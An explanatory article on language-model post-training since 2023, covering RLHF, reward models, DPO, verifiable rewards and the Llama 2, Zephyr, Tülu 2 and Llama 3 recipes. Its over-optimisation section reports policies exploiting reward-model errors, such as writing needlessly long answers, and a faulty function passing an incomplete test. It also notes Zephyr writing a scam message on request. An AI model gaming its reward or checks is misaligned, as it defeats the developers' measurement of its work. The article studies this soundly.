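# Post-training recipes since 2023 and how far they replaced learned reward models

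## Preference comparisons, reward models, DPO and verifiable rewards

Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining, and it shapes how a language model answers and acts. Pretraining teaches a network to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a very large body of text. A network with only that training tends to continue a prompt instead of answering it. Lambert (2026) gives an example in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the 405-billion-parameter base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 outputs George W. Bush's name, then continues with text about executive orders, gambling law and the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through post-training, outputs only Bush's name and his dates in office.

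Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful reply, so in 2022 developers usually trained a model to score replies. They collected human comparisons between responses, trained a second network, called the reward model, to predict them, and then trained the assistant to score well on it. From 2023 on, they replaced parts of this process with other methods. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the assistant on the comparisons without a reward model. For maths and code, a program can check whether the answer is right. For other tasks, a language model can write an assessment of the response, sometimes against a rubric (a written list of criteria). *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) dates the changes roughly by year: a single pipeline in 2022 and 2023, DPO followed by program-checked rewards in the open recipes of 2024, large-scale reinforcement learning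 in 2025, and many specialist models merged into one by distillation in 2026.

### The three steps of InstructGPT

The 2022 pattern comes from InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors and trained the model in three steps, as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*.

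The contractors first wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, some written by the contractors and some by OpenAI's customers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate the answers. This step is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's responses to each of 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 preference pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected response. The team used these pairs to train the reward model, a copy of the SFT model with its output layer replaced so that it produces a single number. The last step was reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The model being trained is called the policy because it chooses outputs. This step used 31,000 prompts and no further human labels.

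The contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. The preference labels were noisy, though, and contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. The reward models predicted the choices of contractors in their training data with 72% accuracy and those of other contractors with about 70%.

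### From comparisons to a score

Turning "this one is better" into a number takes a model of how people choose. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, derives from a simple assumption: every response has a hidden positive strength $p$, and the chance that response $i$ beats response $j$ is $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $p = e^{r}$ gives scores $r$ that can take any value, and the formula becomes

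$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores mean a 50% chance of winning, a lead of 1 means 73%, and a lead of 2 means 88%. To train the reward model $r_\phi$, one makes the observed choices as probable as possible. For a prompt $x$ with preferred response $y_w$ and rejected response $y_l$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

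The model uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to every score for a prompt would not change its predictions. The DPO derivation depends on this property. The model, which Lambert calls "a useful approximation," also assumes that a single number per response settles every comparison, so it cannot represent a group of people who favour A over B, B over C and C over A.

With a reward model in hand, the third step is to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

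$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big).$$

The second term is the KL penalty. The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the log of the ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under a frozen reference model, here the SFT model. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy drifts from the reference. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly drift is penalized. The penalty is useful because the reward model was trained only on responses like those of the SFT model, so its scores are less reliable for responses that differ more from them. It also keeps the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

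InstructGPT used proximal policy optimization (PPO) to maximise the reward. The policy generates a response, and the reward model scores the complete response. Another network, the value network, predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. The advantage is the reward actually earned minus this prediction. If the value network predicted 0.45 at some token and the response went on to earn 0.73, the advantage is 0.28, and PPO raises the probability of that token. PPO also clips the ratio between a token's new and old probability to a narrow band around 1, which limits how much one batch can change the policy. A run therefore involves four networks: the policy, the frozen reference, the reward model and the value network. GRPO, an algorithm from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, drops the value network and instead compares each response's reward with the rewards of other responses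 to the same prompt.

### Deriving DPO

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the same objective and asked what its solution looks like. For any reward $r$, define a policy that takes the reference model and tilts it towards high reward:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big), \qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

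$Z(x)$ is the normalising term that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this definition into the objective for a single prompt, and collecting terms, leaves

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big).$$

The first part does not depend on $\pi$. The second is never positive and reaches zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy. This result is of little direct use because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which takes far too much computation.

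The useful move is to run the equation backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Up to a term that depends on the prompt alone, the reward is $\beta$ times a log-probability ratio. Now put this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula, which needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, and it cancels. What remains involves no reward model, only the probabilities that two language models assign to two responses. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, gives the DPO loss:

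$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response to 2 nats (units of natural logarithm) above its value under the reference model, and lowered that of the rejected response to 3 nats below. The implicit rewards are then 0.2 and −0.3, so the margin is 0.5. Since $\sigma(0.5)$ is about 0.62, the loss is $-\ln 0.62$, or about 0.47. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference, so the margin is zero and the loss is $\ln 2$, about 0.69. The margin also affects the size of the update through a weight on the gradient. The weight is $\sigma(-0.5)$, about 0.38, for this pair, compared with 0.5 at the start and 0.62 for a pair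 with a margin of −0.5, where the rejected response has the higher implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without this weighting.

The margin would be the same 0.5, and the loss identical, if the log-probability of the chosen response had fallen by 1 nat and that of the rejected one by 6. Lambert notes that in practice DPO often lowers the probability of both responses, the rejected one by more, and that the freed probability may go to outputs outside the pair. It is still unclear how much harm this does.

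DPO doesn't need a reward network, a value network or responses generated during training, but it still needs preference labels. A person or a model has to decide which response in each pair is better, and DPO works the same way whether the label comes from a contractor, a prompted language model, or a scalar reward model trained for the purpose. According to Lambert, most of the popular datasets for DPO and related methods now take their labels from a strong language model. If a developer reports only that it "used DPO", we therefore know how the policy learned from preferences but not where those preferences came from.

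Rafailov and colleagues tested models of up to 6 billion parameters and found that DPO matched or beat PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue. Lambert reads several later comparisons as putting DPO slightly behind RL methods, probably in part because its preference pairs usually come from earlier or different models, whereas RL trains on the current policy's outputs. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that DPO's implicit reward is also generally worse than an explicit reward model at telling good responses from bad. DPO is attractive mostly because it is cheap and simple to run, which matters a lot when a team wants to try many versions of its data.

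### Rewards from programs and from written judgements

Some tasks don't require preference comparisons. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for training in which a program checks the output. If a prompt asks for 17 times 24, the program finds the final answer in the response, compares it with the stored answer, 408, and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. An RL algorithm such as PPO then uses that number in place of a reward model's score.

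Code is checked in a similar way, with unit tests in place of the stored answer. Suppose the prompt asks for a function that returns the largest number in a list. One test checks that the function returns 9 for the list 3, 9, 4, and another checks that it returns −2 for the list −2, −7. A function that starts its search from zero passes the first test and fails the second. If the developer had written only the first test, this faulty function would have received full reward. This weakness is characteristic of verifiable rewards, because the checker makes no statistical errors but covers only what its writer thought to check. Similarly, a check that only matches the final answer rewards a correct number even if the reasoning behind it is bad.

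Verifiable rewards and outcome reward models both score whether an answer is correct. An outcome reward model is a trained network that predicts correctness, and it can be wrong like any trained network. RLVR instead uses a program that runs tests on the answer or compares it with a known one. This requires a working test suite or a known answer, which rules out most essays, advice and conversation.

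A generative reward model is a language model that judges one response or compares two in writing. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) gives "3 out of 5" and "Response 1 is better" as typical verdicts. The reward can be the written score or, as *Reward Auditor* (2025) defines it, the log-probability that the model assigns to the token naming the winner.

### Reward over-optimisation

A learned reward is an estimate, and a policy trained hard against it will exploit its errors. InstructGPT used a KL penalty partly to prevent this. Later in 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the first careful measurement of how bad the problem gets, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human labels would have been too expensive, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard in place of humans. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they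 used these labels to train smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the proxies and measured how the gold score changed.

The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score went on rising. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

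Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants that differ between the two methods, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in the KL penalty. Best-of-$n$ means drawing $n$ responses and keeping the one that the proxy scores highest. Its gold reward peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and falls beyond that point. The team fitted the best-of-$n$ formula on data up to $n=1{,}000$ and found that it still held at $n=60{,}000$, which is unusually good evidence for a curve of this kind.

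Larger reward models and more comparisons both delayed the damage from over-optimisation. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size barely beat chance. To the team's surprise, larger policies did not over-optimise more than small ones. The KL penalty made the gold score level off earlier and did not improve it for a given amount of drift, so its effect was much like stopping the run early. Gao and colleagues warned that this KL result might depend on their settings. The setup also leaves out the gap between what labellers mark as better and what people actually want, so real training could go wrong in ways that the curves do not show. To illustrate over-optimisation, they describe a proxy that has learned to prefer longer answers because longer answers were better in its training data. The team had seen optimised policies write very long answers to questions that needed short ones.

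Removing the reward model does not prevent overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the RL formula for overoptimization to DPO and similar methods and found that it fitted the results well. It used GPT-4's verdicts as the gold standard because there was no proxy score to plot. Overoptimization occurs in both cases because DPO, like a reward model, is fitted to a finite set of preferences.

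*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) estimates how much gain a set of preference comparisons can support. It used proxy reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The achievable gain grew roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows. The smaller of $\log M$ and $K$ therefore sets the limit. Allowing a large $K$ with few comparisons risks over-optimisation, while too small a $K$ wastes data. The proof makes the simplifying assumption that rewards are independent and normally distributed, but the formula fit the experiments closely, with $R^2$ between 97% and 99%. Where data is the limit, doubling the gain requires raising the number of comparisons to its fourth power.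 This makes it attractive to use a program that can check a million answers without labels, on tasks where such a program exists.

### What a learned judge can do in a recipe

RL is only one of the places where a reward model, or any other learned judge, can enter post-training. The main uses are these:

- giving the reward during RL, as in InstructGPT's third step;
- selecting responses for SFT;
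- labelling preference pairs, which may then go into DPO;
- initialising PPO's value network.

Developers usually select responses for SFT by rejection sampling. They have the current model write many responses to each prompt, commonly 10 to 30 or more, score them with a reward model, and fine-tune the model on the best. They can pick the best responses for each prompt or across all prompts. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four responses each. Taking the top response per prompt keeps one for every prompt, while taking the top five overall keeps two for the third prompt and none for the fifth, whose responses all scored poorly. Fine-tuning uses the ordinary SFT loss, so the reward model affects the policy only by determining which responses it is trained to imitate.

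The least visible use of a reward model is as a starting point for the value network, which has to predict the eventual reward from a partial response. A reward model suits this role because it already maps text to an estimate of quality. Ouyang and colleagues initialized their value network this way. This was one reason they kept the reward model at 6 billion parameters when the policy had 175 billion, because training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable, which made it less suitable as a value network. They also used the reward model's score to choose which SFT checkpoint to carry forward.

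### Three meanings of "replaced"

The claim that developers have replaced the reward model can mean at least three things. The weakest is that no scalar reward model supplies the reward in the RL loop. This is true of a run in which a program checks the responses, even if PPO's value network began as a reward model. It is also trivially true of a recipe with no RL, even one that still uses a reward model. Llama 3, by Lambert and Timbers' account, had no online RL and used a reward model that "only filters" responses.

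A stronger claim is that the recipe uses no scalar reward model at all, whether to select data, label pairs or initialise a network. Checking this requires a description of the data pipeline, and developers tend to publish more about their algorithms than about how they filter data. An even stronger claim is that the recipe uses no learned judgement at all. This excludes generative reward models and language models that label preference pairs or grade against a rubric, so only people and programs can judge the outputs.

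| Recipe | No scalar reward model in the RL loop | None anywhere in the recipe | No learned judgement anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, reward model, PPO (InstructGPT) | false | false | false |
| Reward model filters responses, then SFT and DPO (Llama 3) | true | false | false |
| SFT on human answers, then DPO on pairs labelled by a language model | true | true | false |
| SFT on human answers, DPO on human-labelled pairs, then RL with program checks | true | true | true |

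The last row depends on how DPO is classified, since Rafailov and colleagues hold that a policy trained this way is itself implicitly a reward model. It is reasonable to leave that implicit reward out of the count, because people make the preference judgments and no separate network scores the outputs. Borrowed data is harder to classify. A developer may train no reward model but fine-tune on responses from another company's model, which was itself shaped by years of reward modelling. Distillation from specialist models raises the same difficulty within a single company, because the final student may learn only from its teachers' token probabilities, while any reward models were used to train the teachers.

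## 2023: Llama 2's two reward models and the first models tuned with DPO

Meta trained Llama 2-Chat, the assistant it released in July 2023, with two reward models, where InstructGPT had used one. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes versions with up to 70 billion parameters. Meta began with SFT, first on public instruction data and then on 27,540 examples from hired annotators. When it compared 180 of those examples with answers from the fine-tuned model, the model's answers were often just as good, so it had annotators spend more of their effort comparing answers and less writing them.

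### Llama 2-Chat's comparisons and reward models

Each annotator wrote a prompt, saw two responses from different versions of the model, and chose one. The annotator also rated the chosen response as significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better / unsure". Meta collected 1,418,091 of these comparisons, more than eight times as many as Anthropic's public helpfulness and harmlessness sets combined.

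Annotators judged helpfulness and safety under separate guidelines because the two can conflict. Detailed instructions for making a bomb, for example, might help the person who asked for them but are unsafe. Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. Both started from checkpoints of the chat model, which gave them the same knowledge as that model. A reward model with less knowledge might fail to recognise false statements and give them high scores.

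The standard reward-model loss uses only which response won. Meta added a margin $m$ that depends on how strongly the annotator preferred it:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l) - m\big).$$

Suppose the reward model scores the preferred response 1 point higher than the other. Without a margin, the loss is about 0.31. With a margin of 1, it is about 0.69, the same as for equal scores without a margin, so training pushes the scores further apart. Meta used large margins for clear preferences and small ones for slight preferences. Adding the margin made the helpfulness model more accurate, mostly on pairs where one response was clearly better.

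Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch to test the reward models. Accuracy here is the share of pairs in which the model gave the annotator's choice the higher score, so guessing would get 50%.

| Reward model and test pairs | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness model, helpfulness pairs | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.9% | 54.7% | 63.2% |
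| Safety model, safety pairs | 94.3% | 76.3% | 65.7% | 55.3% | 64.5% |

The overall figures are lower than the 72% reported for InstructGPT, but the two projects tested on different pairs, and many of Meta's pairs were close. Human annotators also agreed with each other less often on close pairs. Touvron and colleagues argue that accuracy on clear pairs matters most for improving the chat model. The helpfulness model did almost as well on safety pairs, at 62.8%, while the safety model reached only 56.2% on helpfulness pairs. GPT-4, asked to choose the better response in each pair, matched the annotators on 58.6% of helpfulness pairs and 58.1% of safety pairs.

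### Why Meta kept retraining them

Meta collected annotations in weekly batches. Each round of training changed the chat model's responses, and a reward model trained only on older responses could quickly lose accuracy on the new ones. Before each new round, Meta therefore collected comparisons of responses from the latest chat models and used them to update the reward models. The reward models were still improving with more data when collection ended.

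Repeatedly updating the reward models with new comparisons is a practical response to the over-optimisation that Gao, Schulman and Hilton had measured the year before, because the new data corrects some of the errors that the policy would otherwise exploit. Meta also compared its reward models' scores with those of a more general reward model trained on public datasets. It saw no divergence and suggested that the repeated updates might be the reason.

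The team produced five successive versions of the model, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Until V4, the team used only rejection sampling, selecting answers with the best reward model available at the time. Only the 70-billion-parameter model generated these answers, and the smaller models were also trained on the selected ones. At first, each version was trained only on samples from the version before it, and V3 became worse at writing rhyming poems. Adding the best samples from all earlier versions fixed this.

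After V4, Meta applied PPO to the checkpoint that rejection sampling had produced. Only at this point did a reward model supply the reward in an RL loop. PPO needs a single reward, so Meta combined the two scores with a rule:

$$R_c = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt carries a safety tag or } R_s < 0.15,\\ R_h & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $R_s$ is the safety score and $R_h$ the helpfulness score. If a response to an ordinary prompt scores 0.60 for safety and 0.90 for helpfulness, its combined score is 0.90. If its safety score were 0.10, its combined score would be 0.10, however helpful it was. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses below the 0.15 threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of all unsafe responses, which made the safety tags on prompts important. Meta then rescaled the combined score and subtracted the usual KL penalty.

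Human evaluators compared the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat with ChatGPT on about 4,000 helpfulness prompts. Llama 2-Chat won 36% of the comparisons and tied 31.5%. Excluding ties, it won about 53%. When GPT-4 was the judge, on a different set of prompts, it preferred Llama 2-Chat more than 60% of the time. The human evaluation had no coding or reasoning prompts, so it provides little evidence about those skills.

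### UltraFeedback: preference labels from GPT-4

Rafailov and colleagues published DPO in May 2023, two months before Llama 2. DPO still required preference pairs, and few groups could pay for a million human comparisons. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) provided a large public preference dataset rated by GPT-4.

UltraFeedback contains 63,967 instructions from six public datasets. Each instruction was answered by four models drawn at random from a pool of 17, which included GPT-4, GPT-3.5, several versions of Llama 2-Chat and some much weaker models. This gave 255,864 responses. GPT-4 then scored each response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, using a written description of each score, and wrote a reason for each score it gave. It saw all four responses together, which made its standards more consistent.

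To check the labels, Cui and colleagues had three students compare 400 pairs drawn from UltraFeedback and three other test sets. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices among win, tie and loss. That was about as often as any two students agreed with each other (55% to 58%). GPT-4 was less reliable on coding, maths and logic, where the students' verdicts matched the correct answers, as worked out by an expert, more closely than GPT-4's did.

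### Zephyr with and without DPO

Zephyr-7B, released in October 2023 as Zephyr-beta, used these ratings for DPO, and its post-training data had no human labels. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, started from Mistral 7B, an open base model, and used about 200,000 dialogues generated by GPT-3.5 for SFT. They then turned UltraFeedback into one preference pair for each of its roughly 64,000 prompts. The chosen response had the highest average score, and the rejected response was picked at random from the other three.

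The team measured the results mainly on two chat benchmarks. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn questions, and GPT-4 rates the answers from 1 to 10. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, and GPT-4 compares each answer with one from an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003.

| Training of Mistral 7B | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO without SFT | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| SFT | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| SFT, then more SFT on the top-rated UltraFeedback responses | 6.19 | 78.5% |
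| SFT, then one epoch of DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% |
| Final Zephyr: SFT, then three epochs of DPO | 7.34 | 90.6% |

After one epoch of DPO (one pass through the training data), the MT-Bench score rose by 0.36, but the change on AlpacaEval was well within the margin of error of about 1.2 points. The third row uses the same prompts and ratings, which allows a direct comparison. Imitating the best responses made the model worse, while contrasting them with weaker ones made it better. DPO also had to follow SFT, because the model trained without SFT failed to learn the format of a conversation.

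The final Zephyr model scored higher on MT-Bench than the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat, which scored 6.86, and slightly lower on AlpacaEval, where Llama 2-Chat had a 92.7% win rate. GPT-4 rated Zephyr's training data and also graded its answers on these benchmarks. Tunstall and colleagues note that GPT-4 is known to favour models trained on its own outputs and long answers that may be wrong.

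Zephyr remained much weaker than proprietary models at maths and coding. To show that DPO had improved the model's maths, the team picked an example about a startup that invests $8,000 in its first year and half as much in its second. The SFT model gave a total of $16,000, and the DPO model correctly gave $12,000. Asked about a third year at half the second year's amount, the DPO model correctly worked out $2,000 but again gave the total as $12,000 instead of $14,000.

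### Tülu 2 and Mixtral Instruct

Until November 2023, it was unclear whether DPO would work on much larger models. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Camels in a Changing Climate*, applied it to Tülu 2, a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 2. They used 326,154 examples for SFT, some by people and many from GPT models. For DPO they took a filtered version of UltraFeedback and copied Zephyr's settings. At 70 billion parameters, the results were these:

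| Benchmark | What it tests | SFT | SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | chat, judged by GPT-4 | 86.6 | 95.1 |
| MT-Bench | chat, judged by GPT-4 | 7.49 | 7.89 |
| MMLU | factual knowledge | 67.3 | 67.8 |
| GSM8K | school maths | 73.0 | 71.5 |
| BBH | reasoning | 68.4 | 66.0 |
| Codex-Eval | coding | 68.5 | 68.9 |
| TydiQA | questions in several languages | 53.6 | 35.8 |

DPO clearly raised the chat scores but barely changed those for maths and coding, except that the 13-billion-parameter model gained 3.5 points on GSM8K. On the maths questions in MT-Bench, DPO lowered the scores of the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models by at least 0.8 points and left the 70-billion-parameter model's score almost unchanged. Each MT-Bench category has only about ten questions, so these results are weak evidence of harm, but they don't show an improvement.

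Some of the chat gain may come from length, because the 70-billion-parameter model's AlpacaEval answers became about 40% longer after DPO and GPT-4 tends to rate longer answers higher. The large fall on TydiQA is probably because most of the training data was in English. Ivison and colleagues found that UltraFeedback contained prompts from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, so they left that benchmark out of their comparisons. Zephyr's reported TruthfulQA score has the same problem.

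The French company Mistral AI released Mixtral Instruct in December 2023. The model uses 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters for each token. In *Mixtral of Experts*, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024) report that they used SFT and then DPO on a "paired feedback dataset", but they don't give its size or say who labelled it. Mixtral Instruct scored 8.30 on MT-Bench, close to GPT-3.5's 8.32, but they report no score for the model before DPO, so readers can't tell how much DPO contributed.

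Mixtral also did well with human judges. On 22 December 2023, it had a rating of 1121 on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between anonymous models, ahead of every listed version of GPT-3.5. Of two models built on Llama 2 70B, Tülu 2 with DPO had a rating of 1110 and Llama 2-Chat had 1077, a gap that corresponds to Tülu 2 winning about 55% of their match-ups. Tülu 2 did at least as well with users as Llama 2-Chat, whose training used more than a million human comparisons. The two models also had different SFT data, so the gap can't be attributed to DPO alone.

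### Had these models done without a reward model?

Zephyr and Tülu 2 had no RL loop, and their developers trained no scalar reward model, but both still learned from a reward model in a broader sense. GPT-4 served as a generative reward model, and its scores determined every preference pair. The judging had moved to an earlier stage, before training began, and to another company's model, which had itself gone through RLHF. It is unclear whether Mixtral Instruct also did without a scalar reward model, because its preference labels could have come from people, a prompted language model or a scalar reward model.

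The same ratings could also train a conventional reward model. Cui and colleagues did this with UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter scalar model trained on UltraFeedback and several public datasets. Across four test sets, it agreed with human choices on an average of 71% of pairs. They then used it to train a chat model, UltraLM-13B, with PPO, which raised the chat model's average win rate on three chat benchmarks from 52.9% to 69.7%, as judged by GPT-4. The chat model still trailed GPT-3.5 on maths and code. Xwin-LM, another 2023 model built on Llama 2, also combined AI preferences with PPO. At 70 billion parameters it scored 95.8 on AlpacaEval and 7.53 on MT-Bench, compared with 95.1 and 7.89 for Tülu 2 with DPO. These models differ in too many ways to show which algorithm is better, a question that controlled comparisons examined in 2024. However, their results suggest that cheap labels from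 a strong model explain much of the improvement that people credited to DPO.

Training with DPO on UltraFeedback also left out information that Meta's method used. Meta's margin reflected how strongly an annotator preferred one response over another. Zephyr's pairs reduced GPT-4's scores to a winner and a loser, so a narrow win counted the same as a wide one. Meta's reward models were also trained on new responses from each version of the chat model, whereas UltraFeedback was a fixed set of responses from other models. Any new fault that DPO introduced in Zephyr's responses would therefore go unjudged during training.

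Neither Zephyr nor UltraFeedback had an equivalent of Meta's safety reward model. Tunstall and colleagues acknowledged that they aimed only at helpfulness. When they asked Zephyr for a scam text message, it wrote one and added a disclaimer that the message was for educational purposes.

### Memory, stability and team size

DPO keeps two networks in memory during training, while PPO usually keeps four. If each has 70 billion parameters stored in two bytes, the weights alone take 280 gigabytes for DPO and 560 for PPO. Gradients and optimiser data add more to both. PPO must also generate new responses throughout training. At Meta, the system that made training fast made generation about 20 times slower, until the engineers gathered the model's weights on each machine before generating. Even then, each PPO step on the 70-billion-parameter model took about 330 seconds, so a run of 200 to 400 steps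 took between 18 and 37 hours.

The second reason was stability. Rafailov and colleagues described RLHF as "a complex and often unstable procedure", and *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a badly trained reward model can spoil the policy that learns from it. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists easier implementation and more stable training among DPO's main benefits. The strongest evidence from 2023 is that Ivison and colleagues used Zephyr's settings on a model ten times the size without trouble, although they stressed that DPO needed a very low learning rate. But when Tunstall and colleagues ran SFT for more than one epoch, longer DPO training made Zephyr worse.

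DPO also suited small teams. Meta had to organise annotators week after week and keep retraining two reward models. Zephyr's paper has 14 authors and Tülu 2's has 11, compared with nearly 70 for Llama 2's, though the comparison is rough because the Llama 2 team also pretrained the model. Zephyr's training runs typically took two to four hours on 16 A100 GPUs, and Tülu 2's largest DPO run took about a week on a 512-core TPU system. Both teams could also download UltraFeedback, so they didn't have to pay for their own preference labels.

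## 2024: Llama 3 and other large recipes that combined DPO with a reward model

Zephyr and Tülu 2 were trained using DPO without a reward model. When Meta, NVIDIA and Alibaba used DPO in 2024, all three trained reward models as well. Meta used its reward model to choose responses for fine-tuning Llama 3, NVIDIA to rank preference pairs for Nemotron-4 340B, and Alibaba to score responses during RL for Qwen2.5. Two research groups also compared DPO with PPO that year, and both found that PPO did better on average, whereas Meta had found that DPO did.

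### One round of Llama 3's post-training

Meta described its recipe in July 2024, when it released the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Meta ran six rounds of the same cycle, each starting with new human comparisons.

Meta's annotators held conversations with the models, averaging nearly four turns, and at each turn they compared responses from two different models. They rated the one they preferred as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better than the other. They could then edit it themselves or tell the model how to improve it, so some prompts had three ranked responses, with the edited one ranked first. About 82% of the comparisons were in general English, and the rest covered coding, other languages, and reasoning and tool use. As the models improved, Meta asked annotators for harder prompts.

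Meta trained Llama 3's reward model from the pretrained network, using comparisons from every round so far. It kept only pairs in which the annotator had rated the winner "significantly better" or "better". It also dropped the margin term from Llama 2's loss, because the margin helped less as the dataset grew. Removing the close pairs may also have made the margin less useful, since the remaining pairs varied less in preference strength.

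In the rejection sampling step, the latest chat model wrote 10 to 30 responses to each of the annotators' prompts, and the reward model picked the best one. The chat model was usually the best checkpoint from the previous round, but Meta sometimes used the one that was strongest at a particular skill.

For supervised fine-tuning (SFT), Meta trained the pretrained model on the selected responses, synthetic data for particular skills, and a small amount of human-written data. This step started again from the pretrained model, so earlier rounds influenced it mainly through the data they had produced.

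The SFT model then went through DPO on the newest preference pairs. The responses in these pairs came from the best models of the previous rounds, so they resembled what the current model would write. Older pairs can still help a reward model learn what people like, but in DPO they adjust the probabilities of responses that the current model might never produce.

Meta also averaged the weights of models it had trained with different data or settings. It did this for the reward models, the SFT models and the DPO models.

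### Changes to the DPO loss

Meta used a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and set $\beta$ to 0.1. It also made two changes to the loss to keep training stable.

The first change was to exclude formatting tokens, which mark who is speaking and where a message ends, from the loss. The same end-of-message token appears in both the chosen and the rejected response, so DPO trains the model to make it more likely in one and less likely in the other. Meta suspected that this conflict made some models repeat themselves at the end of a response or stop abruptly.

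The second change was an extra term that rewards the model for keeping the chosen response likely:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - 0.2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big].$$

The ordinary DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two responses, so it doesn't penalise a chosen response for becoming less likely. If the new term uses the log-probability of the whole response, a chosen response that loses 1 nat adds $0.2 \times 3 = 0.6$ more to the loss than one that gains 2 nats, even when the gap is the same. Meta added the term to preserve the model's formatting and stop the probability of chosen responses from falling.

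Meta also tried PPO and other algorithms that train on the model's current outputs, but preferred DPO because it needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially on IFEval. This benchmark tests instructions that a program can check, such as a limit on length. Meta gave no scores comparing DPO with the other algorithms.

### The reward model as a data filter

Most of Llama 3's SFT data came from models, so Meta had to remove a lot of poor examples. It also used the reward model for this, scoring the examples and marking those in the top quarter as high quality.

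Earlier versions of Llama 3 also rated the examples, scoring general English on a three-point scale for accuracy, instruction-following and tone, and code on a two-point scale for bugs and whether the response met the user's intention. Only examples with full marks counted as high quality. These ratings often differed from the reward model's, so Meta kept an example if either method approved it. Meta chose this rule because it found the most good examples on an internal test set.

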